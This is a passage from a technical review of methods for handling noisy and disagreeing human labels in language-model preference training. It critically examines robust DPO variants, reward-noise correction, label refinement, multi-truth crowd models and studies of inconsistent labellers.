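where ε(x) is the flip rate for that comparison. With one flip rate per labeller, this would be the Crowd-BT formula from the previous section.

The next table compares how strongly four losses push a model towards the recorded order when the flip rate is 0.2. A negative number is a push towards the reversed order.

| Model's probability for the recorded order | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Flipping-Aware DPO |
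|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

When the model strongly disagrees with a label, robust DPO pushes the model towards that label harder than ordinary DPO does, and relies on other comparisons to compensate if the label is wrong. Flipping-Aware DPO instead treats the label as probably wrong and pushes the model only weakly. If ε(x) is above 0.5, it pushes the model towards the reversed order.

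The method predicts the flip rate ε(x) by logistic regression from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and the scores that DPO implies for them. It uses the average and the absolute difference of each. After a warm-up, training alternates between the flip-rate model and the language model. The warm-up relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise noise.

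Xu and colleagues prove that the method would learn the same preferences as training on clean data if the flip rates were right. They also prove that the flip-rate estimates converge if the language model's preferences are already right. Neither result covers the usual situation, in which both the flip rates and the model's preferences start out wrong.

Another limitation is that the features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so the predicted flip rate cannot depend on whether the longer response won. If labellers favour length, a label for the longer response is more suspect than a label for the shorter one, but the method gives both the same flip rate.

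### Is 39% of a preference dataset wrong?

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on single responses labelled good or bad, instead of on pairs. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost. One set contains the responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

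cost(i, j) = (distance between texts i and j)² + loss(label i, prediction j)

A label matches poorly if it contradicts the predictions for all similar texts. SelectiveRM leaves a chosen share of the worst-matching labels unmatched and trains on the rest.

Pan and colleagues choose that share using Cleanlab, a separate tool for detecting suspicious labels. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (39%) in Anthropic's HH dataset. It flagged 48% of SHP, another dataset of human preferences, but only 1% to 6% of each of three others. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples as potentially noisy but report no comparison with trusted labels, so these results don't show how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

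False alarms may also be common in HH. The analysis seems to have treated the two responses in each comparison separately, since it has nearly twice as many samples as the dataset has comparisons. But a good response can lose to a better one. If labellers always chose the better of two randomly drawn responses, a classifier that knew the exact quality of each response, but saw only one at a time, would still disagree with 25% of the labels. The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they have a rating or severity level for each response.

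Agreement rates also make a 39% error rate look doubtful. If labellers independently reversed 39% of their choices, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 61% of the time. Anthropic's researchers were surely not perfect judges, yet they agreed with their labellers about 63% of the time.

SelectiveRM's assumption about similar texts also offers little protection against shared errors. SelectiveRM may discard a minority's correct labels, as may the flagging of single labels described earlier. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise resembles a genuine pattern.

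### Correcting the reward model's mistakes

El Mansouri and colleagues make their correction later, when a reward model is already guiding the training of a language model. Their method therefore corrects the reward model's errors and leaves the human labels alone. Each answer is right or wrong, and the reward model gives it 1 or 0. If ρ₊ is the probability of rewarding a wrong answer and ρ₋ is the probability of failing to reward a right one, the corrected reward is

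(observed reward − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. To estimate the two error rates, the researchers take a fifth of the dataset, corrupt half of the correct answers, and count how often the reward model misjudges the answers. The mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM rewarded 2% of the wrong answers but failed to reward 39% of the right ones.

Dr.GRPO, the training algorithm used in most of the experiments, generates several answers to each problem and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes ρ₊ from the numerator, so the correction just multiplies every difference from the average by the same number, which is 1.7 for AceMath. This is much like taking larger training steps while weakening the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. The original GRPO algorithm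 also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the correction, so the researchers replace that divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors.

### Tests with artificial flips

Researchers usually test these methods by taking labels they trust, flipping some of them, and measuring how much of the lost performance a method recovers. The table shows one result for each of three methods. The first row gives average reward, with a maximum of 1, and the others give accuracy.

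| Test | Ordinary training, no flips | Ordinary training, with flips | Corrected training, with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO, film reviews, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flipping-Aware DPO, HH Golden, 40% flips | 98.9% | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Noise-corrected Dr.GRPO, maths problems, ρ₊ = 10% and ρ₋ = 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |

In the first test, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews, and an automatic sentiment classifier determined which reviews were better. Label smoothing scored 0.83, lower than ordinary DPO. Robust DPO reached 0.99 within 200 training steps, as did ordinary DPO on clean labels. In theory, a 40% flip rate requires extra data, but the task may have been too easy to show this.

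Xu and colleagues scored each comparison with a logistic model of the features described above and flipped every label that scored above a threshold. They gave their method only the length features, to make the test harder, but the noise still had nearly the form that the method assumes. Robust DPO, which assumes a constant flip rate, reached only 56.8%. The test shows that modelling varying flip rates can help a lot if the model is roughly right, but it doesn't show that real mistakes follow such a pattern.

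In the mathematics test, a small Llama model did better with corrected errors than with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, which helps a model generalise. But the correction multiplied differences in reward by 1.4, so larger updates or a weaker penalty could also explain the result.

Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the three datasets where Cleanlab had found few problems. On HelpSteer, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, but the best existing methods had reached 0.066. These tests did not include HH and SHP, the datasets with the highest noise estimates.

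### Tests on mistakes that nobody added

Xu and colleagues also trained on data without artificially flipped labels. On UltraFeedback, Flipping-Aware DPO predicted 73.1% of the test preferences, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO. However, an AI judge preferred each trained model's responses to the starting model's at the same rate, about 67%. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, so this experiment didn't test the method on human disagreement. On HH Golden, every method predicted more than 96% of the preferences, which left few mistakes to correct.

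El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction with existing reward models, whose mistakes were real. With AceMath as the reward model, the small Llama model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of language model and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 percentage points. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. Multiplying the uncorrected rewards by various constants could show whether larger updates improve accuracy as much without the estimated error rates.

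These problems also have known answers, so the error rates could be estimated. For human preferences, a developer would need trusted labels to estimate them, and a single pair of error rates would still not account for mistakes concentrated in particular kinds of response.

### Revising the demonstrations instead

Before preference training, developers usually train a language model on demonstrations, which are examples of good responses. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied training in which both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small language model supplied both to train a larger one. The small model's mistakes came from a lack of skill, so they were more realistic than randomly flipped labels.

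Their alternative to preference training uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the other half.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the comparisons about which the supervisor is most confident.
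5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised demonstrations, then repeat.

The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems when a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion.

| Method | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

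Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest this could be because the demonstrations were also unreliable and the supervisor's mistakes were systematic. If a supervisor nearly always misjudges a certain kind of problem, there are too few correct labels for that kind to outweigh the wrong ones, and robust DPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO would.

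They also found a conflict in how far DPO should move the model. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, or the model learns the supervisor's mistakes. But a model trained on bad demonstrations has to move a long way to improve. Retraining from scratch on better demonstrations avoids this conflict.

A method that recovered the right preferences would help, since DPO improved the model when the supervisor always chose the better answer. But changing the loss gives a model no new information about which preferences are wrong. Choosing comparisons more carefully made a bigger difference in these experiments. One round of DPO reached 36% accuracy using the 15% of comparisons the supervisor was most confident about, and 32% using all of them.

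Ye and colleagues repeated the main experiment with people, who had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and at most a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, revising the demonstrations improved a 70-billion-parameter model faster than DPO did. The researchers think the comparisons were fairly reliable despite the time limit, so this experiment mostly tests how to recover from poor demonstrations.

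Iterative label refinement still depends on the supervisor's judgement. When the researchers replaced demonstrations without asking the supervisor, the models got worse. The revised demonstrations become more accurate only if the supervisor chooses the better response more than half the time. A supervisor who consistently prefers one kind of wrong answer will add more of those answers to the training data.

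## What do noise models do when the labelling task is poorly defined?

The methods described so far assume that each comparison has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. That assumption can fail when a project asks which of two responses is more "helpful" without defining the word, because careful labellers may interpret it differently.

Suppose ten labellers judge the same pairs of responses. Six take "helpful" to mean thorough, four take it to mean brief, and everyone applies their own reading perfectly. The two readings lead to the same choice on half of the pairs, so the labels are unanimous there and split six to four on the rest.

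A Dawid–Skene model with two classes converges on the six labellers' interpretation of the task. EM starts from the vote shares, which give the thorough response a 60% chance of being correct on each contested item. Averaged over all items, the estimated accuracy is then 80% for the six and 70% for the four. With these accuracies, the odds for the thorough response on a contested item are 4⁶ / (7/3)⁴, or about 138 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. The next accuracy estimates are 99.6% for the six and 50.4% for the four, and they soon settle at 100% and 50%.

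If the developer wanted brief answers, half of the inferred labels are wrong, and the model gives each of them a probability close to 1. The model rates the four labellers who did what the developer wanted as no better than chance, so it gives their votes zero weight. Majority voting would choose the same labels, but the count of six to four would show that the labellers disagreed.

### Why more items do not help

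Collecting more items doesn't correct the result, because each new batch contains the same split. The brief reading also has a Dawid–Skene solution, in which the four are always right and the six are right half the time. That solution fits less well because under it six people's labels are coin flips, instead of four people's. Each item's labels are four times as probable under the thorough solution, so ten items' labels are more than a million times as probable.

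More labellers would only show how common each reading is among the people the project recruits. If 60% of a large pool read "helpful" as thorough and the project picks ten people from it at random, there is a 17% chance that most of them read it as brief. The model would then give the opposite answer on every contested item, with the same certainty. There is also a 20% chance of a five–five split, and then the two solutions fit equally well.

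### What agreement and model fit leave out

The ten labellers form 45 pairs. The 21 pairs who share a reading always agree, and the other 24 agree half the time, so the average agreement rate is 73%. This is about the same as the rate in the early summarization and instruction-following projects. The same rate could come from labellers who each err 16% of the time, from coin flips on 54% of the items, or from two groups who read the task differently but make no mistakes.

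The Dawid–Skene model predicts that two of the labellers who took the instructions to mean "brief" will agree on half of the items, but they agree on all of them. A test for leftover correlation would detect this and show that the labellers' errors are not independent, but it would not show why. The developer may have meant "thorough", in which case four people misread the instructions, or "brief", in which case six did, or may never have decided. The labels are identical in all three cases, so no statistic calculated from the labels can distinguish them.

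Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point out that for some tasks a reasonable analyst could assume one right answer or several. For example, one platform may hold that its written policy determines whether a post is "dehumanizing", so labellers who give a different answer are mistaken. Another may treat a post as more dehumanizing the more labellers say it is.

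For the second kind of task, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier against one labeller at a time and averaging the scores. In the example, a classifier that always picks the thorough response scores 100% against the Dawid–Skene labels, and one that always picks the brief response scores 50%. Averaging over individual labellers gives 80% and 70%, which better reflects how divided the labellers are. When a task has one right answer that nobody has observed, and every mistake does equal harm, they find no theoretically justified way to evaluate a classifier against human labels.

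### Four sources of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy divides the causes of disagreement about toxic comments into differences between labellers, problems with the text, unclear task descriptions and randomness. A similar division works for preference comparisons.

| Source | Example | Pattern in the labels | Data that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Someone clicks the wrong response | Scattered across people and items | The labeller withdraws the answer on review |
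| Hard items | One of two long proofs has a subtle mistake | Concentrated on certain items, whoever labels them | More time or expertise brings people together |
| Unclear instructions | "Helpful" could mean thorough or brief | The same people side together on many items | People define the word differently, and agree once they have one definition |
| Different values | People disagree about when a model should refuse | The same people side together on many items | People understand the question in the same way and still disagree |

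If enough people label each item, the labels alone can help separate slips from hard items. But unclear instructions and different values can produce identical labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that labellers may share values but disagree about what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" mean.

A project could run a small experiment to test whether labellers disagree because the word "helpful" is vague. It would randomly give half of its labellers one definition and the other half another. If the vague word caused all the disagreement, as in the two-readings example, agreement within each half would rise from 73% to 100%. If agreement hardly changed, the cause would more likely be values, difficulty or slips.

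One disagreement can also have several sources. A labeller may have an unusual reading of the instructions, find the item hard and click carelessly.

### Relabelling the same feedback data

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends mainly on the items, the labellers or the form of the task. They took 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each comparison went to two of 33 computer-science students, who rated both responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the students about "quality" and deliberately left the word open to interpretation.

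Agreement was similar for ratings (weighted kappa of 0.48) and comparisons (0.43), which doesn't support the common view that comparisons are more reliable. Preferences derived from each student's ratings matched that student's direct choices 60% of the time, with "no preference" as a third option.

The students also disagreed about different items in each format. The amount of disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. The two sets of most disputed items had an overlap score of 0.25, where identical sets would score 1 and unrelated sets of this size about 0.11. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

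The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two labels are a poor measure of how disputed an item is. Suppose labellers choose at random on the same 54% of items in both formats and always agree on the rest. In each format, two labellers would agree by chance on about half of the random items, so the correlation between disagreements in the two formats would be only 0.32, even though the same items are hard in both.

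The correlation is evidence against fixed interpretations of quality as the main explanation in this study. If every student had a settled idea of quality, the same pairs of students would disagree about the same items in both formats. The results fit better with interpretations that changed with the format, or with unstable answers.

The study did not include a version with a precise definition of "quality", so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from the word's vagueness. Its test of different labellers compared people with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, not one group of people with another. The models mostly agreed closely with one another, but the items they disagreed on hardly overlapped with those that people disagreed on.

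### Separating difficulty, bias, noise and individual truth

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method that psychologists and survey researchers use to separate real differences from measurement error. Their basic model assumes one truth per item. The tendency of labeller i to label item j correctly on occasion t is

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for its difficulty, ρᵢ for the labeller's lasting habits and σᵢⱼₜ for passing influences such as tiredness. A logistic or similar function turns this tendency into a probability.

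To allow for individual truths, they replace μⱼ with

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how labeller i interprets item j. In the two-readings example, all the disagreement comes from δ. The Dawid–Skene model has no such term, so it treats the four brief readers' interpretation as a high error rate.

Estimating these terms takes more than one label per person. Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from the other in 500 pairs, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without being told who had written them. A labeller who rejects their own earlier answer probably made a slip, while one who still accepts it probably has a stable reading.

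Under the fitted models, a typical labeller has an 18% chance of departing from the consensus label and a 7% chance of later rejecting their own explanation. This suggests that slips account for only part of the disagreement. But the rejection rate varied a lot between labellers, and an explanation that a labeller accepts again may still be wrong.

The researchers also propose a test of whether a task has one truth or many. It models the log-odds that a judge accepts a labeller's answer to an item as a constant plus effects for the labeller, the judge, the item and the labeller–judge pair. If the item effects vary much more than the others, people are probably trying to measure the same thing. If some pairs consistently accept each other's answers, they may share an interpretation of the task. The test would detect the two groups in the "helpful" example, since people would accept every answer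 from their own group but only half of those from the other.

| Source of variation in VariErr | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single truth, but the table only weakly supports this. They say the clearest sign of individual truths is that labellers and pairs vary far more than items, but here they vary far less. The largest effect is for judges, and a judge who rejects many explanations may simply be strict. In four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own work, so a tendency to accept one's own explanations would produce some of the variation between pairs.

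The study is also limited to one task and four people. Its "occasions" are two ways of scoring the same labels, so it doesn't directly measure how a person's answers change over time. The researchers acknowledge that pairs could agree because they share a shortcut, training examples or expertise, and call the pattern "evidence toward, not a proof of" multiple valid interpretations.

### Why preference labellers diverge

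In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a comparison as diverging if labellers preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The table gives the most common causes they identified. A comparison could have more than one.

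| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The most common cause resembles the two-readings example. For one prompt, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the labellers had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer.

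Sometimes the ambiguity is in the user's request. When a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database), the model introduced itself as a server in one response and displayed a database command prompt in the other. A clearer definition of "helpful" would not show which one the user wanted.

The researchers inferred these causes from the comparisons and did not ask the labellers. Three of the researchers classified the same 50 comparisons from each dataset and agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Even when two responses differ in length, the labellers may have disagreed for another reason. The sample also leaves out disagreements in which nobody had a strong preference, where indifference and slips may be more common.

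### Is disagreement information or error?

Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and that combining labels into one answer discards this information. The filter discussed earlier comes from their approach, CrowdTruth. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from mental health, where experts' disagreement about AI safety seemed to come from different professional frameworks and norms.

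In 2022, Plank introduced the term "human label variation" to distinguish legitimate disagreement from mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that preserving this variation is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves a model.

The opposing view, which also has evidence behind it, is that much disagreement is plain error. People often choose differently when asked the same question again. The 2023 toxicity survey cites a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to mislabel posts as hate speech. It also notes that some online workers misstate where they live to qualify for better-paid tasks, then misunderstand local terms. A project that kept every label as a perspective would also keep these mistakes.

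Citing *Diverging Preferences*, Xu and colleagues write that pure labelling error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the error category in that paper covers mistakes in the models' responses, which labellers may have missed or weighed differently. The paper has no category for labellers' own slips, so it can't be used to put an upper limit on how common they are.

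Evidence that several answers are acceptable also needs a comparison with chance. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 locally relevant prompts. Three people judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. The paper argues that choosing a single winner hides answers that are valid from different cultural or historical perspectives. For instance, one could date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

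The participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every response had a 65% chance of acceptance and participants decided independently, about 80% of prompts would have more than one response with majority support, which is close to the 79% reported. The result shows that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice would hide, but it is not evidence of groups with different perspectives. Chua and colleagues also collected written reasons, which are better evidence of such groups.

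The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an error. Xu and colleagues classify misunderstanding the instructions as an error and real ambiguity in the task as legitimate variation. The four labellers who read the instructions as asking for brief answers could belong in either category. They made an error if the developer meant "thorough" and said so clearly elsewhere, but not if the developer left the choice open. Their labels are informative in both cases because they show that people can read the instructions in more than one way.

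### What reward models learn from divided labels

In the two-readings example, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all ten labels would ideally give the thorough response a 60% chance of winning on contested items, a score gap of 0.41. If the developer trains it on the inferred Dawid–Skene labels instead, it learns as large a score gap in favour of the thorough response on contested items as on unanimous ones.

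Real reward models seem to be poor at identifying contested comparisons, even when they are trained on every label. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify comparisons on which labellers had strongly opposed preferences. Ordinary reward models had AUCs (the measure used earlier for the mammogram classifiers) between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

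The researchers then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts an average and a variance, so a response that some people love and others dislike can have a middling average and a high variance. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted which response people preferred about as well as an ordinary reward model. A version that predicts the share of labellers who would give each rating scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect some disagreement but miss much of it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this approach with four datasets that have several labels per comparison.

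Predicting disagreement also doesn't explain it, because mistakes, differing values and unclear instructions can all spread the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a rule set in advance to separate error from real disagreement. The rule discards ratings that contradict the recorded preference, and treats differences in how bad the losing response is rated as real disagreement. On contested items in the example, it would discard the ratings of whichever group had not supplied the recorded preference.

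Evaluation can add to the problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge chose a winner in 74% of the comparisons that people disagreed on, about as often as when they agreed. On one test of AI models, models responded to six of the most divisive ambiguous prompts by asking the user to clarify, and the judge marked five of those six responses as the loser. A developer who relied on such scores would have a reason to train models to guess.

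### Models with several truths

A model can allow each item to have more than one true label. Tian and Zhu, in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, present a method for tasks with several reasonable answers, where labellers form groups that favour different ones. In a simple model of this kind, each labeller j belongs to group 1 or group 2, written g(j), and each item has one true label for each group, z₁ and z₂. The probability of the labels on item i is

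P(labels on item i) = Σ π(z₁, z₂) ∏ⱼ θ(j, z_g(j), x(i, j))

where the sum covers every combination of z₁ and z₂, and π gives the frequency of each combination. This is the Dawid–Skene formula, except that each labeller's accuracy is relative to their own group's truth.

The two-truth model fits the "helpful" example perfectly. If each response is equally likely to come first, four patterns of labels are possible, each with a probability of 1/4. The ordinary Dawid–Skene model gives each pattern a probability of only 1/32, because it treats the brief readers' labels as four independent coin flips. The probability of each item's labels is therefore eight times as high under the two-truth model. The groups are also easy to find, because a thorough reader and a brief reader have less than a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on ten items in a row.

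This improves on the ordinary model by estimating that all ten labellers are accurate, reporting both answers to each contested item, and showing that the groups have six and four members. A developer who saw these results would know that something needed attention.

Finding groups is harder in most preference datasets because they have one label per comparison and no record of who gave it. A 60–40 split between two readings then looks the same as one reading with 40% of the labels flipped. People may also switch readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a cautious answer may suit a safety-critical question but annoy someone in casual conversation. A labeller who judges by caution in some comparisons and by tone in others doesn't belong to either group. Even when a model finds clear groups, their members may share a mistake or have copied one another.

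The two-truth model also can't identify which reading the developer wanted. Swapping the names of the groups leaves the probability of the labels unchanged, so the labels support "thorough" and "brief" equally as the intended meaning. Choosing the larger group's reading gives the Dawid–Skene answer again, which depends on who happened to be recruited.

In this idealised example, the developer could settle the question by labelling one contested item, because that label would match only one group. The developer's label would supply the definition that the instructions left out. Another labeller's answer would show only how one more person reads the word.

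## What if labellers have no settled answer to give?

In the two-readings example, every labeller had a fixed idea of "helpful" and would have given the same answers a week later. But in the experiment described earlier, people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time. The noise models covered so far treat a changed answer as an error, which assumes that the labeller has a true answer. Research on surveys and decision-making suggests that some people have no settled answer.

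### Answers without opinions, and opinions made on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to human feedback, starting with Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. On several political issues, the same people's answers at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion on these issues but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

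Slovic's 1995 paper "The Construction of Preference" describes how people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. They may choose A over B directly but give B the higher score, or choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". The students whose ratings matched their direct choices only 60% of the time may also have been forming their preferences as they answered.

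The difference between these cases and ordinary error shows when someone scores the same response many times. With ordinary error, each score is a true score plus a random slip, so the average gets closer to the true score as the scores accumulate. If the person has no opinion, the average shows only how they tend to use the scale. If they construct a preference each time, the average reflects things they care about, but it also depends on what came to mind each time.

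For example, a labeller might choose response A 90% of the time when thinking about accuracy and 30% of the time when thinking about warmth. If each consideration comes to mind half the time, the labeller chooses A 60% of the time. If earlier items in the session make accuracy come to mind 80% of the time, that rises to 78%. Neither figure is more correct, so there is no fixed answer to measure an error rate against.

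### Asking the same question again

You can't tell from a single label which of these processes produced it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating identical items to find non-attitudes, and rewording items without changing their meaning to find constructed preferences. A routine check would repeat 5% to 8% of each person's items, in a later session if possible, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

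They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough only for a rough screen for inconsistent labellers, and consistent answers may still be wrong. With 20 two-way choices, someone who flips a coin every time has a 25% chance of matching at least 12 of their earlier answers. Someone who normally repeats 70% of their choices has an 11% chance of matching fewer than 12.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

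Few datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items in two datasets that record who gave each score. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to AI models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

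The researchers converted each prompt into a vector and paired items whose vectors were close together, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of the seven, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For instance, one request for a story about animal cruelty was more graphic than the other. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the labeller gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful, which is a sensible answer.

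The researchers judged that the other three pairs made the same request in different words. For these requests, 82 of 281 pairs of scores (29%) differed by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. But the first wording also averaged 15 points higher, so labellers may have seen a real difference between them. Two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6, and 89% of people scored them within 15 points of each other.

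The PRISM count is also uncertain because a robustness check in the same paper lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference between this count and the 683. The larger set may include pairs of different responses to a single prompt. PRISM's 8,011 conversations each began with up to four responses, which would make up to about 48,000 such pairs. People should score two responses differently when one is better, so inconsistent scores in these pairs would be expected.

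### What the exact repeats show

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 44 involved the same prompt, response and AI model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by what they thought had caused the difference.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
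| Measurement problem | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The greeting scores are hard to explain as a considered change of mind. But the 44 cases can't show how common such instability is, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. Estimating that would also require counting the exact repeats that received similar scores.

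The researchers classified the cases by their own judgement, mostly of the content. They generally counted a large difference as a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content were classified that way. They acknowledge that an absent opinion and a very unstable one could produce the same scores. Careless use of the slider could also produce them. Only four of the 44 cases involved questions of values, where the researchers consider the problem most important.

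PRISM's design also makes it harder to tell whether people's scores changed over time. After the first turn of a conversation, people saw two responses from the same model, which could be identical by chance. That may explain one published example, in which a person thanked the model for investing advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply. If the two copies appeared side by side, the scores are not evidence of change over time. Kirk and colleagues also accept that the scale adds noise to each person's scores. In four of the nine published examples, one of the scores was exactly 50, perhaps because the slider started in the middle and the person left it there.

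### Inconsistency and harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent labellers judge harm differently. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so they used another measure. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random groups of the person's scores)

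A ratio near 1 means a labeller's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Labellers with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). The less consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper concludes that less consistent labellers tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not just random noise.

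A labeller who draws careful distinctions between prompts can look unstable on this measure. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from mild to severe. A strict labeller scores them 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and a more permissive one scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If random groups of either person's scores have a variance of 1,000, the strict labeller's ratio is 0.01 and the permissive one's is 0.8. The permissive labeller counts as far less consistent, even though both might give the same scores if asked again. The correlation could arise without any unstable answers. In the paper's statistical model, about 11% of the unexplained variation in the ratio lies between people and 51% between themes, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on how mixed each theme's prompts are.

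The paper says that removing inconsistent labellers changes the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives a lower figure. The researchers repeatedly sampled five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, using a score of 50 as the cutoff. Sampling from the more consistent half instead of from everyone changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. Sampling from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 verdicts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two. The paper also says filtering shifts average scores by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

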